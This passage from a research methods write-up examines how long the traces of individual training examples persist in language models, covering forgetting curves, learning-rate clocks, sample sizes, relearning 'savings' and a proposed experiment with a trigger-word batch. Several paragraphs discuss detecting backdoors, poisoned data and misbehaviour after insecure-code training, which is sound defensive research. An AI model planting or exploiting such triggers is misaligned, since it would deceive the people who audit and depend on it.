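The last two curves are nearly the same over the measured range, but one predicts that almost nothing will remain after long training, and the other predicts that a sixth of the effect is permanent. Telling which is right requires longer measurements.

Davidson and Mozer tested whether the formula that best fits the start of a forgetting curve also best predicts the rest. They trained a network to answer questions about coloured shapes, one task after another, and fitted a power law and an exponential to the first half of each curve. The power law fitted that half much better, with an average squared error of 0.0045 compared with 0.0198 for the exponential. The exponential predicted the second half slightly better, with an error of 0.0192 compared with 0.0232.

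The curves of Chang and colleagues call for similar caution. They describe their result as a power law, but their equation is a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. Unlike a power law, that line reaches zero. For repeated passages in a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, the line reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, but they followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps.

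The choice of baseline can make an effect appear to level off above zero. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that after a language model trained on a special batch, the share of the batch it had memorized fell and then levelled off above zero. This floor was higher in larger models and after repeated exposure. But the paper counts a token as memorized if the model ranks it first, and Wei and colleagues point out that this is the same as measuring accuracy. A model that had never seen the batch would also predict many of the batch's tokens correctly, and larger models would predict more of them. Comparing the model with a twin trained without the batch would show how much of the floor came from the batch.

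### Steps or summed learning rate

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much training followed an example when the learning rate changes, because a step near the end of annealing hardly moves the weights. An alternative is to add up the learning rates of all the steps after the example. The next table gives this sum as an equivalent number of steps at OLMo 2's starting rate, assuming that insertions were spread evenly over the run.

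| Documents | Steps since insertion | Equivalent full-rate steps | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted after step 20,000, at the end | About 2,000 | 110 | 82% |
| All, 1,000 to 2,000 steps later | 1,500 | 750 | 68% |
| All, 4,000 to 6,000 steps later | 5,000 | 2,500 | 39% |
| All, 12,000 to 16,000 steps later | 14,000 | 7,000 | 19% |
| Inserted before step 4,000, at the end | About 21,700 | 9,900 | 21% |

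The latest documents kept more of their effect after 2,000 steps than the average document did after 1,500, so counting steps makes them look unusually durable. They kept more because the training that followed them, measured by summed learning rate, amounted to only about 110 full-rate steps.

The new clock does not remove the slowdown. It doubles all three pooled rates and leaves their proportions the same, because stretches of any length are centred, on average, on the middle of the run, where the learning rate is half its starting value. Pooling documents that trained at different learning rates may still cause part of the slowdown, because the documents that fade quickly account for most of the early decline and the slower ones for most of the later decline. If every document faded exponentially at a speed proportional to the learning rate, a pooled curve that passed through 68% at 1,500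 steps would reach about 31% at 5,000 and 3% at 14,000. A single exponential through the same point would reach 28% and 3%. The measured values are 39% and 19%, so differences in learning rate can explain only a little of the slowdown. Differences between the documents themselves, or between directions in weight space, would have to explain the rest.

Some traces may need another measure of training time, such as the number of steps multiplied by the square of the learning rate, which fitted the slow decay of internal representations in experiments by Luo and colleagues. They ran the same fine-tuning at three learning rates and checked which measure made the curves coincide. Anyone measuring persistence could do the same before comparing results from different schedules.

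### How many examples and how many runs

The number of pairs needed to detect an effect depends on its standardized size d, the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For one exposure in OLMo 2, d was 0.71. The usual approximation for a one-sided test is

n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / d)² ≈ (2.49 / d)²

where 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.71, n is 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. An effect a tenth as large would need about 1,230 pairs, because the number grows with the square of the reduction.

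An experiment should have enough examples to detect the effect at the last measurement, not only at its peak. If an effect falls to a fifth of its size while the noise stays the same, detecting it takes 25 times as many pairs. The noise can also change. After the full post-training of OLMo 2, 89% of the average effect remained, but d had fallen to 0.55, or 77% of its earlier value, so the same test would need 21 pairs.

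Adding more documents to one training run is no substitute for repeating the run. The 13 pairs are enough to detect an effect in that model, but they allow only one comparison between its overall behaviour and its twin's. *Lost but not erased* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling model seeds, so they reflect differences between training runs. Zhou resamples facts within each trained model and cautions that three seeds are too few to describe variation between runs.

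### When a test finds nothing

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that the experiment was too small. To claim that an effect has practically disappeared, researchers need to state beforehand the smallest effect they would care about, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. Suppose a developer worries about a backdoor that works on 1% of prompts. If none of 100 test prompts triggers it, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and the test had a 37% chance of missing a backdoor with a rate of exactly 1%. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a success.

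The limit also has to be achievable. Zhou planned to treat two models as equivalent if a measure of distance between their predictions was below 0.03, but the distance never fell that low in any run that left the model working properly. Even models that differed only in random seed were 0.040 apart. Comparing a few such models first would have revealed the problem.

The choice of prompts can also hide an effect that persists. For each invented passage, Chang and colleagues tested an exact sentence, a paraphrase, and a sentence that required the model to combine several statements. One passage described a fictional government of Mars that opened embassies on two of Jupiter's moons, and a combined test asked the model to complete a sentence about that government's foreign relations. Training raised the likelihood of the combined conclusions least, but in most cases that gain faded more slowly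 than the others. Someone who tested only the original sentences would overestimate the initial effect and might underestimate how long it lasts.

Tests of a backdoor should also include partial and misspelled triggers, other languages, and prompts that resemble the poisoned documents. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, GPT-4o misbehaved mainly on prompts that resembled code, so most of the misbehavior did not show up on the standard questions. The twin has to answer all the same prompts, because any model will give some odd answers to a long list of them.

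### Measuring how fast a model relearns

A model may fail every question about a fact and still relearn it faster than it would learn a new one. Psychologists call this difference "savings", a measure of memory that Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in 1885. The model could also relearn faster because it is familiar with the names, the possible answers or the form of the question, so a fair test has to control for these.

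Zhou did this with 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One statement was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact appeared in three versions of the training history:

- In the learned history, the model saw the correct statement.
- In the control history, it saw Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together.
- In the wrong history, it learned that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

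Zhou rotated the facts between histories in different runs so that no history had easier facts. All the models then trained on the same stream of new facts. After 100 steps, Zhou made a separate copy of the model for each test fact, trained it on that fact, and measured how much the correct answer gained on seven alternatives over the first 16 updates. Zhou reset the optimizer's running averages for each copy, so only the weights could carry over effects of earlier training.

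The models gained an average of 0.177 nats more on facts they had learned before than on control facts, and the difference was clear with all three seeds. The wrong history gave no measurable advantage over the control (−0.002 nats), which suggests that practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element did not cause the difference. Zhou estimates that earlier learning saved 0.69 of the roughly four updates needed to teach a new fact, or about 18%.

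But the models had not completely forgotten the old facts. The correct answers still had an advantage of about 0.4 nats when relearning began, and a higher starting point can affect how fast a model learns. The savings remained after two statistical adjustments for this, but both rely on comparing facts that started at similar levels, and there may have been few of those. Savings also stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the remaining advantage fell and recovered. Accuracy and relearning speed therefore seem to measure partly different things.

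For larger amounts of material, researchers can count the steps the model needs to relearn it to a chosen accuracy. *Lost but not erased* tests its speech models every 100 steps and interpolates between the two nearest results. Any relearning test should use a copy of the checkpoint, because relearning puts the example back into the model.

### An experiment on one unusual batch

None of the experiments described so far took one strange batch in pretraining, separated its content from the size of its gradient, and followed both through fine-tuning. A small laboratory could do this with a 150-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, which takes about 11,400 steps with batches of 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

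The researchers would write 512 documents that each begin with the same nonsense word and make a surprising claim about an invented subject. They would pair documents of similar length and difficulty, then toss a coin to choose one from each pair for the unusual batch of 256. At step 3,000, they would save the complete training state and continue training from it in four copies that differ only in the next batch.

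| Copy | Batch at step 3,000 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | The original batch | Baseline |
| Ordinary | Different ordinary text | Measures the divergence that any change causes |
| Unusual | The 256 chosen documents | Measures the full effect |
| Scrambled | The same documents with their words shuffled, and the update scaled to the same length | Keeps the vocabulary and the size of the update but removes the meaning |

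All four copies would then train on identical batches to the end. The researchers would measure likelihoods at every step for the first 50 steps and at increasing intervals after that, then give all four models the same short supervised fine-tuning. Before and after fine-tuning, they would test the models on the original documents, paraphrases, questions about the claims, and unrelated prompts with and without the nonsense word. They would also train copies of each model on the chosen and the held-out documents and compare how fast the copies learn them.

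| Result at the end of training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the unusual copy favours the chosen documents over their partners | The content of individual documents has survived |
| The unusual copy favours chosen and held-out documents equally | It has kept the shared style or the nonsense word, but not the individual claims |
| Likelihoods match the twin's, but the unusual copy relearns the chosen documents faster | A hidden trace remains |
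| The unusual and scrambled copies both predict ordinary text worse than the ordinary copy does | The size of the update did lasting damage, whatever its meaning |
| All three altered copies differ from the twin, in directions that change with the seed | Undirected divergence |

The whole design should run with ten seeds. Each run contains 256 pairs, enough to detect a standardized effect on likelihood of about 0.16. A behaviour that gives only one number per run is much harder to measure, because ten seeds are enough to reliably detect only a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Training would process about 96 billion tokens in total. This would take roughly 120 hours on one processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Renting the processor at $3 an hour would cost about $360, not including testing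 and fine-tuning.

Another copy should train on the unusual batch ten times, spread over 1,000 steps. If even this copy shows no effect at its peak, the tests are too weak to detect a trace, and a null result for the single batch would be little evidence that it had no effect. The experiment is also worth repeating with the batch at step 10,000, where a lower learning rate and fewer remaining steps should produce a smaller peak but higher retention.
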